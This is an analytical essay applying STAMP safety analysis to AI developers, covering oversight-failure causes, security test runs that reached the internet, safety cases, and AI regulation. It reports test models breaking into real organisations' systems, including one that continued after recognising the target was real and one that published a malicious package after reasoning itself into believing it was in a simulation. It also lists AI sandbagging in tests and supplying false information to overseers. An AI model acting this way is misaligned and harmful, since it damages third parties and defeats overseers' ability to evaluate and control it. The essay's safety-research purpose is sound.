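In the table of prompts by Barrett and colleagues, each row starts from a violated safety constraint and works back to a property of the AI that could explain it. The causes they discuss include these:

| Part of the loop | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | The company depends on the AI and won't switch it off, or relaxes a rule after a quiet period |
| Process model | Overseers think the AI is less capable than it is, perhaps because it held back in tests |
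| Controlled process | The AI obeys only the commands that suit its goals |
| Actuator | The AI exploits the login system to treat its real controller as an impostor |
| Sensor | The AI supplies false information about what it is doing |

They also consider an AI that disobeys because it recognises that the command would create a hazard. An overseer who sees only the disobedience can't easily tell this case from the others. The table is a useful set of prompts, although some rows, such as "human error", are too general to help an engineer much.

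Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can be both a controller and part of a process that someone else controls. They analyse only the second role, with people as the controllers. They leave out AI that helps human overseers, AI that controls a process automatically, the managers and regulators above the human controllers, and the effects separate systems have on each other.

Those omitted cases are routine at an AI developer. Five of the 15 controllers in Carlucci and colleagues' generic company are AI programs that monitor agents, filter alerts, block actions or review code. An analyst has to consider each one both as a controller that might miss something and as a component that someone has to test. The monitor and the agent may also share blind spots if they are similar models. The two studies complement each other here, but they aren't fully independent, because Sean Fillingham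 worked on both.

### Tests with an open door

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. In six runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

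An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The instructions for each test were to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They also said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Three models behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

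Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The third, an unreleased model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

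*Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports a similar incident, in which an error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI test, also run with Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target.

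Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines were isolated. Relying on this belief, Anthropic told the models that they were offline and ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It says that omitting these safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. The models were also controllers, and their instructions gave them a wrong process model. Better awareness of their surroundings might have prevented some of the harm, although the same awareness can make a model behave unusually well in a test.

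Somebody could have discovered the open connection by trying to load an outside web page from a test machine. Spot checks of the records would have been much less effective. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ = about 4%

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That is fair for the open connection and for the model that stopped, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

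### One contractor, several developers

Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same underlying problem in one test scenario, according to SC Media. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view of their models, but if several developers use the same test environment, one fault in it can spoil all their tests.

Irregular says it has fixed the fault, but its customers still need to know whether the fault affected their earlier tests. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether any other clients were affected. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that Irregular's account, published on 14 August, gives no total. SC Media's commentary suggests that contracts should entitle customers to find out later whether their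 tests ran on a faulty configuration. In STAMP terms, this right would add a missing feedback channel.

Carlucci and colleagues wrote their study before these incidents became public, so the incidents are a rough test of it. The study includes several relevant causes. Its description of the generic company lists misconfigured restricted environments as a known way for agents to escape. Its first hazard covers an AI with more access than it needs, and in one scenario, controllers each assume that another is dealing with a problem.

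However, the researchers drew the boundary around the developer's organisation, so the contractor doesn't appear in the control structure. Their scenarios also don't mention that nobody had checked a test machine's connection. Barrett and colleagues' narrower scope leaves out the contractor too. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that an analysis "is only valid inside the frame it draws" and leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI.

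With 35 general scenarios, at least one would probably match almost any incident, so the matches are weak evidence that the method works. The omission of the contractor is easier to learn from, because an analyst who included it would have to ask how the developer knows that the test machines are offline. In April, the developer had only assumed that they were.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Leveson has criticised companies for often producing one after they have finished the design. Changes are expensive by then, and people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks analysts should start earlier and try to show that the system is unsafe.

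The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance plane supports her criticism. In September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for this type of aircraft, which had been flying for over thirty years, but the safety case left about 40 percent of the hazards open. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

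AI developers now publish documents with a similar purpose. Anthropic, for example, has released risk reports on particular models, and Carlucci and colleagues used those reports as sources. Leveson's criticism applies to these documents too, because the company that wants to use a model also writes the argument that its risks are acceptable.

A developer can reply that it has to do some of this work late. Engineers can analyse an aircraft from its drawings, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. A safety case can also include unfavourable evidence. In one of its reports, Anthropic admits that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. Haddon-Cave himself recommended making safety cases shorter and more practical rather than abolishing them.

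The reply justifies testing the model late, but a developer can analyse the surrounding controls before training begins. It can list the assumptions its argument will need, such as "the test machines can't reach the internet", and assign someone outside the project to try to disprove each one. Admitting a weakness isn't enough. The developers had already acknowledged in public documents that an agent might escape from a misconfigured environment, yet the connection at Irregular stayed open for months.

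### What the law asks developers to disclose

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to Carlucci and colleagues, these developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and produce quarterly summaries. They must report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and protect employees who raise concerns.

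In STAMP terms, the reports and the protection for employees are feedback to a regulator. The law also concerns assessing catastrophic risk and reporting incidents, two of the four tasks for which the researchers found no named person. A company can do both without publishing who is responsible, so the missing names don't show that any company is breaking the law.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. They also agree to define who is responsible for managing these risks at each level of the organisation, which is close to a requirement for a control structure. The code's definition of loss of control, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues think neither the Californian law nor the European code defines loss of control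 precisely enough for consistent oversight.

A reporting deadline also helps only after someone has noticed an incident. Anthropic published its findings within a week of identifying the break-ins, but about three months after the first one.

Published frameworks can show that a control exists, but not whether it still works. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to report regular measurements, such as how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer must check, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. After the incidents at Irregular, an auditor should also ask when somebody last tried to reach the internet from inside each test environment, including contractors'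 environments.
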